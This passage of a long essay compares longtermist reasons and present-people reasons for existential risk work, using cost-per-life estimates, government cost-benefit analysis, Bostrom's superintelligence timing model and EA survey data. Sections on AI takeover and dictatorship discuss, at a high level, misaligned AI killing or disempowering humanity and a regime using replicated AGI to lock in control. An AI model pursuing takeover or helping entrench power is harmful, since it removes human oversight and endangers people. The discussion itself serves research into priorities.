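| Spending | $30 million | $26 billion | $400 billion |
| Assumed reduction in risk | one in a million | 1 percentage point | 0.5 percentage points |
| People alive | 7 billion | 8 billion | 9 billion |
| Expected lives saved | 7,000 | 80 million | 45 million |
| Cost per life | about $4,300 | $325 | about $9,000 |
| Cost per percentage point | $300 billion | $26 billion | $800 billion |

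Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk saves 7,000 people in expectation, and that charities of the kind GiveWell recommends would need $30 million to save as many. Safety work therefore does better than those charities if it can achieve a larger reduction with the same money. Alexander guessed that anyone with $30 million "could probably do much better" than one in a million, but Lifland found this far from obvious. He cited a proposed fund that aimed to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion it spent. By Alexander's calculation, the charities would need $3 billion to save as many people as that reduction would. That is only three times the top of the fund's range, and guesses about existential risk can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

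A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* imagined a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The original project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $26 billion in today's money. If spending that much reduced existential risk by "a mere 1%", it would save lives for $325 each, about a fifteenth of what it costs to save a life by preventing malaria. This figure assumes that the risk falls by a full percentage point. If the risk is 10% and the project removes a hundredth of it, the risk falls by only a tenth of a point and each life costs $3,250.

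The philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote in the same discussion that, on his more optimistic calculations, risk reduction could save the life of someone alive today for about $9,000, and that the same money would save about two people from malaria. The calculations come from *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter he wrote with Carl Shulman. Thornley and Shulman propose a $400 billion programme that they think would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by half a percentage point.

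The commenter and Thornley disagree mostly about how much risk a dollar removes, and the number of people alive matters little by comparison. Thornley's programme costs 15 times as much as the commenter's and achieves half the reduction in risk, so it removes one-thirtieth as much risk per dollar.

They may not even disagree about AI. Shulman and Thornley list about $320 billion in costs, including roughly $300 billion for pandemics and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If that $10 billion produced only a tenth of the programme's benefit, AI work would save a life for about $2,200, compared with an average of about $9,000 for the whole programme. Shulman and Thornley also expect the best parts of the programme to do much better than the average. A donor can choose to fund those parts, so she needs to know their cost per life saved rather than the average.

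### Where the risk reductions come from

Shulman and Thornley justify their numbers by asking readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match what is known about ours. They claim that their programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand such worlds, which would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They call this "a low bar" and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With the lower number, saving a life would cost about $44,000 instead of $9,000.

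In the forum discussion, a commenter who had written *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* called the predicted reduction in existential risk "pretty vibes-based". Thornley agreed that any such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence of how much a given project lowers the risk.

The evidence about malaria is much better. According to a summary of a 2024 GiveWell estimate, seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria could save a life for about $3,000. The calculation uses the price of a month's treatment ($1.37), the number of treatments a child receives, how many children die of malaria, and how far the medicine reduces those deaths. Researchers can compare children who received the medicine with children who did not. They can't test an AI safety programme this way because they can't observe many worlds with and without it.

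Lifland made his own estimates of the cost per life saved for several kinds of work. For pandemics, he started with a paper's estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Combined with Ord's estimate of a 3% existential risk from pandemics this century, this comes to about $104,000 per life. The paper described its estimate as conservative, so Lifland instead adopted an optimistic figure of $1,000. For AI, he used an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He got $375 per life, but had to guess how many years the reduction would take and what the 1% was a percentage of.

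He also listed a cost of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risk work in general, which he took from the proposed fund. A commenter pointed out that this was a price someone had suggested paying. It does not show that any projects are available at that price.

All of these figures are lower than the $4,500 that Lifland used for malaria prevention. He still concluded that the two kinds of work are about equally cost-effective, because he thought the comparison could be off by a factor of ten to a hundred. That is a reasonable reading of his table, and it means that neither is clearly more cost-effective if we count only the lives of people alive today.

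The formula also overstates what people alive today gain from preventing a distant catastrophe, since by 2100 many of them will have died and the rest will be old. The overstatement is much smaller over a decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans who were alive in 2025.

Finally, each further reduction in risk probably costs more than the last. In the discussion of Lifland's post, a commenter who had written about this for 80,000 Hours guessed that the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and the next more than $100 billion. He expected total spending to reach at least tens of billions of dollars over the coming decades. Because a new donor's money adds to what others have already spent, he guessed that it would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the same amount did as part of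 the first billion dollars.

The cost of saving a life through malaria prevention would also rise if someone spent enough on it. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the Against Malaria Foundation's shortfall for 2026 at about $200 million, and says Malaria Consortium could use another $100–200 million a year. A donor could not spend $26 billion on these programmes and still save a life for every $5,000. The comparison with malaria therefore works well for an ordinary donor but badly for the commenter's Manhattan Project.

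### A government protecting its citizens

When the United States government considers a safety rule, it puts a dollar value on reducing Americans' risk of death and asks whether the rule is worth its cost to them. Governments don't usually ask whether they could save more lives by buying bed nets abroad.

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

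Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade when spread evenly over the century. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

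They then test their $400 billion programme, which includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, measures to make nuclear war less likely, and AI safety research. On their cautious assumptions, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
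2. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, this lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

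This conclusion also depends on a guess about how much the programme would reduce the risk, but it would survive a larger error in that guess. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the total risk for the decade. If Ord's estimates are far too high, the programme might not achieve even that.

Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument for the part of the programme that deals with pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad occurs about once a century, the annual risk is 1%. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to cost. The argument is based on a disaster that has already happened, so the government can justify the spending without estimating the chance of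 extinction.

They also think that a government shouldn't base its policy on the value of a vast future. If losing future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, a tiny reduction in existential risk could justify enormous sacrifices by people alive now, such as large cuts to medical care and pensions. Voters would reject this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more than the government does now, but only up to the point where further spending would cost more than the benefits are worth.

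### A donor comparing charities

A donor should expect far more lives saved per dollar than the US government does. The government's lowest value for an American life, $7 million, is 1,400 times the cost of saving a life from malaria. On the cautious assumptions above, Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which easily meets the government's standard. But even when lives saved worldwide are counted, it costs about $44,000 per life, nearly nine times what malaria charities need to save one. Lifland raised this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument, saying that altruists should compare a project with the best ways of doing good anywhere.

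So a donor who cares only about people alive today, and wants to save as many of them as possible, has no clear reason to prefer work on existential risk. She might prefer it if she accepted the commenter's estimate of $325 or found an unusually good project. If she accepted Thornley's estimate of $9,000, she would do better to buy bed nets. Counting lives may also be the wrong comparison, since malaria medicine goes to young children, who have most of their lives ahead of them, while a global catastrophe would kill people of every age.

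Few donors are this strict. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a reply to Thornley, argues that people who reject longtermism usually still count future people, but give them less weight the further away they are. This makes a big difference when the gap is as small as Thornley's. If extinction would also prevent just one further generation of about the same size, and the donor counts those lives equally, the price falls from $9,000 to about $4,500.

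An 80,000 Hours commenter thought that putting existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. He considered this a moderate amount of longtermism. That multiple is tiny compared with the numbers in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", but it goes well beyond concern for people alive today.

Alexander prioritizes preventing extinction for a different reason. Replying to Lifland, he wrote that his longtermism, "such as it is", rests on the idea that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Like Adams, he objects to the end of humanity in itself. Someone who shares this view can prefer existential risk work to malaria prevention, which saves a life for $9,000, without estimating how many people might live in the future. Lifland thought that pitches for existential risk work would be more honest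 if they mentioned this view.

The case based on living people also depends more on how likely a catastrophe is. A commenter on Alexander's post considered an AI risk of one in a thousand over the next 30 years. A longtermist might still see AI as the most important problem in the world, but for someone who counts only present people, eliminating that risk would save eight million lives in expectation, which malaria charities could match for $40 billion if they could use that much money. The commenter thought arguments for a much higher probability tend to be brittle. Nanda likewise accepted that people who reject his risk estimates may need the moral arguments he wanted to leave out.

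Lifland's very rough estimate was that animal welfare charities do as much good with $450 as saving one human life does, and Thornley said that $9,000 could reduce the suffering of about 12.6 million shrimp. Donors who accept comparisons like these may prefer animal charities to both malaria prevention and work on existential risk. However, a strict focus on those already alive would also exclude most of the farmed chickens that benefit from a reform. They live for at most about two years, so most of them have not hatched when someone donates.

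### A person who wants to survive

Someone might instead work on AI safety because she doesn't want AI to kill her. Her fear could be reasonable, since on Shulman and Thornley's estimates a global catastrophe is a much greater danger to her than traffic. But even if the danger is large, her work might not make her much safer.

Suppose her whole career lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. By Alexander's reasoning this is a great achievement, because in expectation it saves about 8,000 people alive today. But her own chance of dying falls by only one in a million, which is about the risk an average American faces from three days of road traffic. The Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million, so at that rate the reduction is worth about $12 to her. If she counts a partner and two children at the same rate, it is worth about $47.

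A better career would make little difference. If she lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, the gain in her own safety would be worth about $1,200. The proposed fund would have paid at least $100 million for that reduction. The very few people who could lower the risk by a whole percentage point, perhaps leaders of powerful countries, would each gain the equivalent of $118,000.

She would do better from a programme that everyone paid for. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would cost each American about $1,200 if the cost were shared equally, and would give each a reduction in risk worth nearly $2,000 on the cautious assumptions. A selfish citizen should therefore want the government to adopt it. But she would want other people to do the work, because she gets the same protection whether or not she takes part. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that "working for a safer world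 is in few people's self-interest".

Lifland reaches the same conclusion in a footnote. He thinks that people who cared only about themselves, their families or a small community would probably do better to enjoy their lives than to spend them on AI alignment. He says fear for oneself might be useful motivation, but warns against relying on an incoherent justification.

If she would enjoy safety research as much as her next best option, and it pays as well, even a $12 benefit to herself is a reason to choose it. She may also choose it out of fear, since people often act on a frightening danger without working out how much they can reduce it.

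A person who accepts that concern for people alive today justifies the work may also be motivated by other things. Nanda wrote that spending your life on unlikely disasters can be depressing, and that he is more easily motivated by intellectual satisfaction and the people around him. He likes spending time with effective altruists partly because they make AI safety feel high-status.

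## When do the two motives recommend different work?

People with one motive should choose different work from people with the other mainly when a catastrophe would leave survivors, or would spoil the future without killing anyone. The two groups also have reason to disagree about how quickly to build advanced AI, because many people alive today would die while waiting for it. Alexander thought such disagreements would rarely matter in practice, but other effective altruists have described cases where they could matter a great deal.

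### Pandemics that leave survivors

Suppose a government can pay for one of two projects. Better masks would lower the death toll of a pandemic from 80% of the world's population to 79%. A sealed refuge would keep 10,000 people alive through a pandemic that killed everyone else. If the two pandemics are equally likely, the masks save 8,000 times as many people. Someone who counts only deaths should buy the masks, but someone who wants to protect a long future may prefer the refuge, because 10,000 survivors might be enough to start again.

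Commenters on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* raised cases like this against Alexander. One wrote that longtermism brings a focus on "the last person", and that bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilisation don't make much sense without it. Another thought the same was true of ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed everyone if a disaster ruins harvests. A third replied that ALLFED's work is probably very cost-effective for people alive today. That seems right for emergency food, which would keep living people from starving, but not for a store of technical manuals meant for the survivors' great-grandchildren.

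People who want to prevent extinction also differ in how much reason they have to build the refuge. Someone like Adams, who cares about humanity as a continuing project, has a strong reason. A doctor who is afraid for her patients has almost none, unless the refuge has places for them.

Longtermists may also care less about most pandemics than the doctor does. Hutchinson (2026) argues in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that humanity could probably survive even a shock that killed the vast majority of people. If so, a longtermist should concentrate on the few pandemics that might kill everyone, while the doctor would want to stop the others too.

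Even total human extinction may reduce the value of the long-term future less than it seems to. MacAskill argues this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a technological civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On these estimates, the chance that extinction would leave the region empty is only about 25%. If the replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than if nobody could replace us.

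This discount matters only to someone who values the future regardless of who lives in it. It doesn't matter to a parent who wants her children to survive, because they would still die even if another species might build cities in 50 million years.

### AI takeover

Many longtermists think a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, is by far the most likely cause of human extinction. Hutchinson explains that a natural disaster would probably leave some survivors, whereas an AI might deliberately kill everyone if humans were in its way.

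AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own, as Forethought points out. So a longtermist who wants to prevent a takeover has to believe that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by people, not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill suspects most readers do believe this. He adds that anyone who feels able to make that judgement has no strong reason to refuse similar ones, such as whether the far future would go better if the United States or China came to dominate the world.

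Someone who wants to prevent extinction needs to know whether people would survive, and doesn't have to compare civilisations. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, MacAskill put the chance that humans would survive past 2100 after losing control to AI at over 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He argued that keeping people alive would take few resources. Current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a few AI systems that cared slightly about humans could spare enough to preserve some. They might do so out of nostalgia, to keep a promise, or to run experiments on people.

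The commenter Tristan Katz answered that there are quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Another commenter, Linch, mostly agreed with MacAskill but thought a takeover that killed under 5% or over 95% of people was more plausible than one that killed about 35%.

MacAskill's estimate is about the survival of the species, so it is a poor guide to the danger any particular person faces. An AI could kill 99% of humanity without causing extinction, since 80 million people would be left. Preserving humans would take few resources, but that doesn't show that AI systems would want to do it, or that they could take power without killing billions.

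If everyone survived, the two motives would lead to very different verdicts. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, describes a scenario in which an AI creates a future of almost no value but conserves humans, much as people have conserved giant pandas, and classes this as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill expects that in most scenarios where humans lose power, they would feel "pretty fine with it". A parent who mainly wants her children to live safely might accept such a future, but someone who hoped for the best humanity could achieve would have lost nearly everything she was working for.

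### Better Futures

MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse made the fullest case for looking beyond survival in "Better Futures", a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, bases the argument on a simple formula:

expected value of the future = chance of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failing to survive as anything in the near term that locks in a future of almost no value. This includes permanent disempowerment by AI as well as extinction.

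In an example that MacAskill says is close to his own view, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century. If it survives, the future is worth 10 points on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100.

| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Survivors get the best feasible future | 80% | 100 | 80 |

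The risk of not surviving therefore takes away 2 points, while falling short of the best future takes away 72, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future from 10 points to 12.5 would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. Another 18 points require solving both problems, because survival is worth more when the future is better.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If humanity had a 99% chance of survival and would achieve only 1% of what it could, falling short would matter almost 10,000 times as much as failing to survive. But if both figures were 80%, the two problems would matter equally, and solving either one alone would raise the future's expected value by 16% of the maximum.

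Many people would choose a figure much higher than 10%. MacAskill defends the low figure by arguing that people who picture utopia usually imagine today's society without its worst faults, which might be worth only a small fraction of the best feasible future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes such a utopia, with a hundred billion happy people, no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. But it concedes that, by common-sense intuition, nobody should give up that world for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Someone who trusts this intuition and expects survivors to build roughly that kind of world has good reason to put survival first.

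MacAskill gives two further reasons to work on the quality of the future. A world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly run, so its future may be worse than average. Also, most people already want to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them and their families, but few are trying to turn a good future into a great one.

He is less sure that anyone knows how to do it. He calls this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are similarly important. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that the case "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are, and presents its suggestions only as potential actions.

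The formula doesn't help someone who only wants to stop people from dying. To her, a 20% chance of failing to survive could mean 1.6 billion expected deaths, and it doesn't matter that the survivors would fall short of an ideal. MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival.

### Dictatorship, digital minds and space

The "Better Futures" argument has its clearest practical consequence in work against extreme concentration of power. Past dictatorships ended partly because dictators died and their successors wanted different things. Forethought describes how a government that dominated the world could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, to avoid this:

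1. It trains an AGI to understand its constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives that AGI control over the machines that do police and military work.
3. It stores copies in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The rulers might also live indefinitely, or design later generations to approve of them, and then they would hardly need force. Such a regime could waste most of the future's value without killing anyone.

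*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where preventing extinction would make the future worse. In it, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but authoritarian control and the loss of cultural diversity would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. The future's expected value would be 95% of its potential with the government, compared with 99% without it.

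Someone who wants to protect the value of the future should therefore vote against the world government, but someone who counts the deaths of people alive today has a strong reason to vote for it. She might still vote against it if she thought life under it would be bad enough.

The paper uses this case to criticise Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome" (any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe). Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that there are many such mild cases. The commenter thought most things that could become locked in and move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. If that is correct,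 Maxipok withstands the criticism, but preventing extinction would still be only part of following it.

Someone who cares only about extinction may still have a reason to oppose dictators. Bella, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, suggested that a totalitarian government might hand more and more control to an AI that kept it in power, which would make it easier for the AI to take over.

Such a link is harder to find for digital minds or space. *Beyond Existential Risk* names both as areas where early decisions could last. Governments might decide the legal rights of digital beings before anyone understands what they are owed, or let the first arrivals claim resources in space. The paper suggests a temporary ban on settling space, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. If most future minds are digital, rules that allow people to mistreat them could do enormous harm, but would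 hardly change anyone's chance of dying in the next thirty years.

Space settlement might not make early decisions permanent, either. A commenter, OscarD, argued that the values behind the first missions to other galaxies could become fixed. Hutchinson answered that later, faster probes might overtake the first ones, though she acknowledged that a sudden burst of technological progress could make a difference.

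### Whether the effects would last

Hutchinson's main doubt about all of this work is that it is extremely hard to do anything now that will predictably affect the world in trillions of years, because the effects of most actions "wash out" within years or centuries. Human extinction looks like a clear exception. If she is right, a person who cares about the vast future should mostly try to prevent extinction, and the two motives again recommend the same work.

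Forethought replies that history has been unpredictable for reasons that may soon disappear, much as a roulette ball bounces wildly before it settles into one slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, their successors had different values, or rivals or new inventions overtook them. Advanced AI might remove all of these limits. Hutchinson accepts that immortal dictators would make lock-in more likely, but observes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring a great deal of new technology very quickly.

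Extinction may not be such a clear exception. Ben Millwood, another commenter, wrote that saving humanity this decade has a huge effect on the long-term future only if the risk of extinction later becomes very low and stays low. Otherwise it only postpones extinction. Most people who expect lasting safety expect it to come from settling space, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. Millwood pointed out that the distance between settlements might also protect ideas and political systems. He still thought it reasonable to believe that only survival can be locked in.

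Longtermists also need the risk to stay low permanently, so they have reason to work on international cooperation or better institutions. Someone thinking of her own lifetime might be content with a vaccine programme that lapses in 2100. A commenter on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* called this practical difference surprisingly under-discussed.

Vasco Grilo added that a permanent change doesn't necessarily have permanent benefits. Suppose the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever. If the ban would have come anyway, a campaign for it only brought it forward, by 3 to 10 years on his estimate. The same could be true of a campaign for digital rights.

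In his May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation.

The lower figure leaves out takeovers after which AI settles the stars, and pandemics after which another species evolves to do so. It is therefore not an estimate of human extinction, and can be consistent with the 20% chance of not surviving in his earlier example. A commenter called Jari asked whether he had considered mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Jari also thought that in the next 75 years someone might invent much easier ways to destroy the world.

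The comparison also depends on how large a "meaningful" effect is. If the future is worth 100 points, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1 point, and so is a 50% chance of losing 2 points. An effect that small would be enough to match the extinction risk, but a donor would also have to know in advance whether an event will make the future better or worse, and be able to change the outcome. MacAskill accepted that this uncertainty lowers his 50% estimate, though not by enough to reverse his conclusion.

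### Futures with vast suffering

So far we have assumed that a longer future is a better one. But some people worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if a later civilisation ran huge numbers of simulated minds in misery. A commenter on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* pointed out that such a future would be bad because of the suffering in it, as well as the potential it wasted.

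Someone who cares only about the future, and expects it to contain more suffering than happiness, has a reason not to prevent extinction. Another commenter on Alexander's post drew this conclusion about pandemics. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, Matthew Rendall similarly wrote that people who give more weight to avoiding suffering than to promoting happiness will worry less about extinction and more about dystopias. Charlie Guthmann wrote that after thinking about the question for a long time, he still found it incredibly uncertain whether reducing extinction risk does more good than harm.

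A person who fears for her family would want to stop the pandemic regardless, but would have little reason to worry about suffering that starts in three hundred years.

Even so, concern about s-risks doesn't always lead people to work on something other than AI. Hutchinson thinks the strongest arguments for worrying about s-risks concern misaligned AI rather than humans in power, in which case alignment research would help with both s-risks and extinction. "Better Futures" says little about s-risks. MacAskill writes that they might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how much anyone can do about them. Moorhouse explained in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused.

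### How long to wait for superintelligence

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept millions of years of delay in exchange for a small reduction in existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people who already exist and reaches a very different conclusion. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing and most diseases. He compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

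His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, people keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

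Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. The average person has a 2.5% risk of dying from ordinary causes during each year of waiting, so waiting makes sense only while the AI is becoming safer quickly enough. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the AI's remaining risk every year. By his formula, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching that level takes about nine years. If it starts at 10%, the best time to launch is immediately.

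Waiting another twenty years would cut the risk from 19% to about 2%. For someone protecting a vast future, the wait would easily be worth it, as long as no other disaster happened in the meantime. But on the model's assumptions, about four in ten of the people alive at the start of the wait would die before the launch.

People who care less about distant benefits should usually favour a later launch. So should people who are cautious about risking their lives, as most are, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have a capable system, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because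 they can then test the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes.

The idea that a person-affecting perspective favours speed is older than this paper. It appears in *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to Bostrom's earlier book. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

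In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people care about them. He also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. And he argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom does not discuss.

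Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. When he introduced a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had set aside an analysis based on minimising existential risk, which "might never get done". In a reply to a critic under another copy of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Häggström thinks this lets him avoid responsibility for a conclusion that politicians and AI companies might take literally.

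The wish to prevent extinction can lead to different answers about how fast to develop AI. A dying man who cares only about himself might accept a very high risk, while his healthy granddaughter would do better to wait. Anyone who minds the end of humanity in itself should want a much longer delay than either life expectancy would justify. People who doubt that AI will extend their lives have little to gain from hurrying.

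Concern for a vast future can also favour risking extinction. A commenter on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* wrote that a total utilitarian would give up a guaranteed five billion years on Earth for a 1% chance of filling the reachable universe with life, even with a 99% chance of extinction.

### If AI begins to look safe

MacAskill foresaw part of this disagreement in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He worried that people who joined the field out of fear would learn how much AI might do for them, perhaps including "a digital immortality of bliss". If they thought the risk small by comparison, they could try to speed AI up. He called this a common view in Silicon Valley but gave no figures. Bostrom later calculated that someone who counts only people alive today can have reason to speed AI up even if the risk is large.

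MacAskill had two other worries. If AI progress slowed for ten years and the danger seemed less urgent, recruits might drift away from the field instead of looking for the next best way to help future generations. If researchers did solve alignment, people who only wanted to survive might stop there, even though someone could still use obedient AI to lock in bad values. He thought a large share of the future's expected value could be lost this way. He compared these problems to telling people to eat less meat for their health. Some will switch from beef to chicken, which does nothing for animals.

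A commenter replied that, among people who accept that AI might kill everyone, hardly any decline to work on the problem because they don't care about future people. The commenter also doubted that gradual efforts to change society's values would matter much if transformative AI was less than 20 years away.

Many current projects do seem to serve both motives. Hutchinson's examples are whistleblower protections at AI companies and a pause in AI development. The first is convincing, since an employee who can speak safely might expose either a dangerous system or an executive's plan to seize power. A pause is a less certain example. It would give people time to prepare for both dangers, but on Bostrom's assumptions a long pause could do living people more harm than good.

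Another commenter on Alexander's post found the overlap suspicious, because adding every future generation to the people you care about is an enormous change in values, and it would be odd if that left your priorities the same. But AI could explain the overlap, since it may be both the most likely thing to kill people this century and the most likely thing to permanently set the course of the future. As long as that remains true, a researcher trying to make AI systems do what people intend is helping with both. The overlap would shrink if AI turned out to be easy to align but also easy for a dictator to use.

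The table shows what a person would choose if they acted on each concern alone. The last two columns divide the extinction-prevention motive into its two parts.

| Case | Value of a vast future | The end of humanity in itself | People alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that kills 99%, compared with one that kills everyone | Killing everyone is far worse, if survivors would rebuild | Killing everyone is far worse | The two are almost equally bad |
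| Refuges and recovery after collapse | High priority | High priority for refuges, and for recovery if survivors might otherwise die out | Low priority, except for measures such as emergency food |
| AI takeover in which humans survive without power | Nearly as bad as extinction, if the AI's future has little value | Not extinction, though humanity's own project may be over | Depends on how many people die and how the rest live |
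| AI takeover in which everyone dies and AI civilisation continues | Bad if that civilisation is worse than a human one | As bad as any other extinction | As bad as anything else that kills everyone |
| Extreme concentration of human power | Possibly as important as extinction | Matters if it makes extinction more likely | Matters to those who would live under it |
| Digital minds and space governance | Possibly very important | Low priority | Low priority |
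| Futures with vast suffering | May matter more than extinction, and may make survival undesirable | Extinction is still bad | Matters if people alive today would suffer |
| Delaying superintelligence | Worth a long delay if it lowers the risk | Worth a long delay if it lowers the risk | Often worth only a short delay, if AI would greatly extend life |

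## What do surveys of effective altruists show?

The two motives often lead people to support the same projects, so a survey that only asks what people support can't distinguish between the motives. The largest surveys of effective altruists mostly ask how much priority each cause should get. Since 2022 they have also asked whether the long-term future matters most, so researchers can compare the two sets of answers.

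Respondents who say that the long-term future matters most give AI risk a higher priority than other respondents do, but the two groups hardly differ on pandemics or nuclear war. Many respondents put existential risks first without agreeing with that view of the long-term future.

### The 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey, which began in 2014. In *EA Survey*, Jamie E and Moss (2024) reported the ratings that about 3,000 people gave to different causes in November and December 2022. A rating of 1 meant effective altruists should put no resources into the cause, and a 5 meant it should be the top priority.

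Respondents were divided on whether effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good", with 46% agreeing and 37% disagreeing. Their answers clustered around "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree", with fewer people in the middle.

The statement is close to strong longtermism, so the 37% may include weak longtermists, who care a good deal about the far future.

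Yet 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to a cause that the researchers labelled longtermist. These causes were AI risk, biosecurity (mainly the prevention of pandemics), nuclear security, other existential risks, and other longtermist work. 47% gave their highest rating to a cause labelled neartermist, such as global poverty or mental health. The figures overlap because people could give several causes the same rating:

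- 38% gave their highest rating to longtermist-labelled causes but no neartermist ones;
- 21% did the reverse;
- 26% gave it to at least one cause of each kind;
- 16% gave it only to causes outside both groups, such as animal welfare.

The longtermist group contained five causes and the neartermist group only three, which gave the longtermist group more chances to include somebody's favourite.

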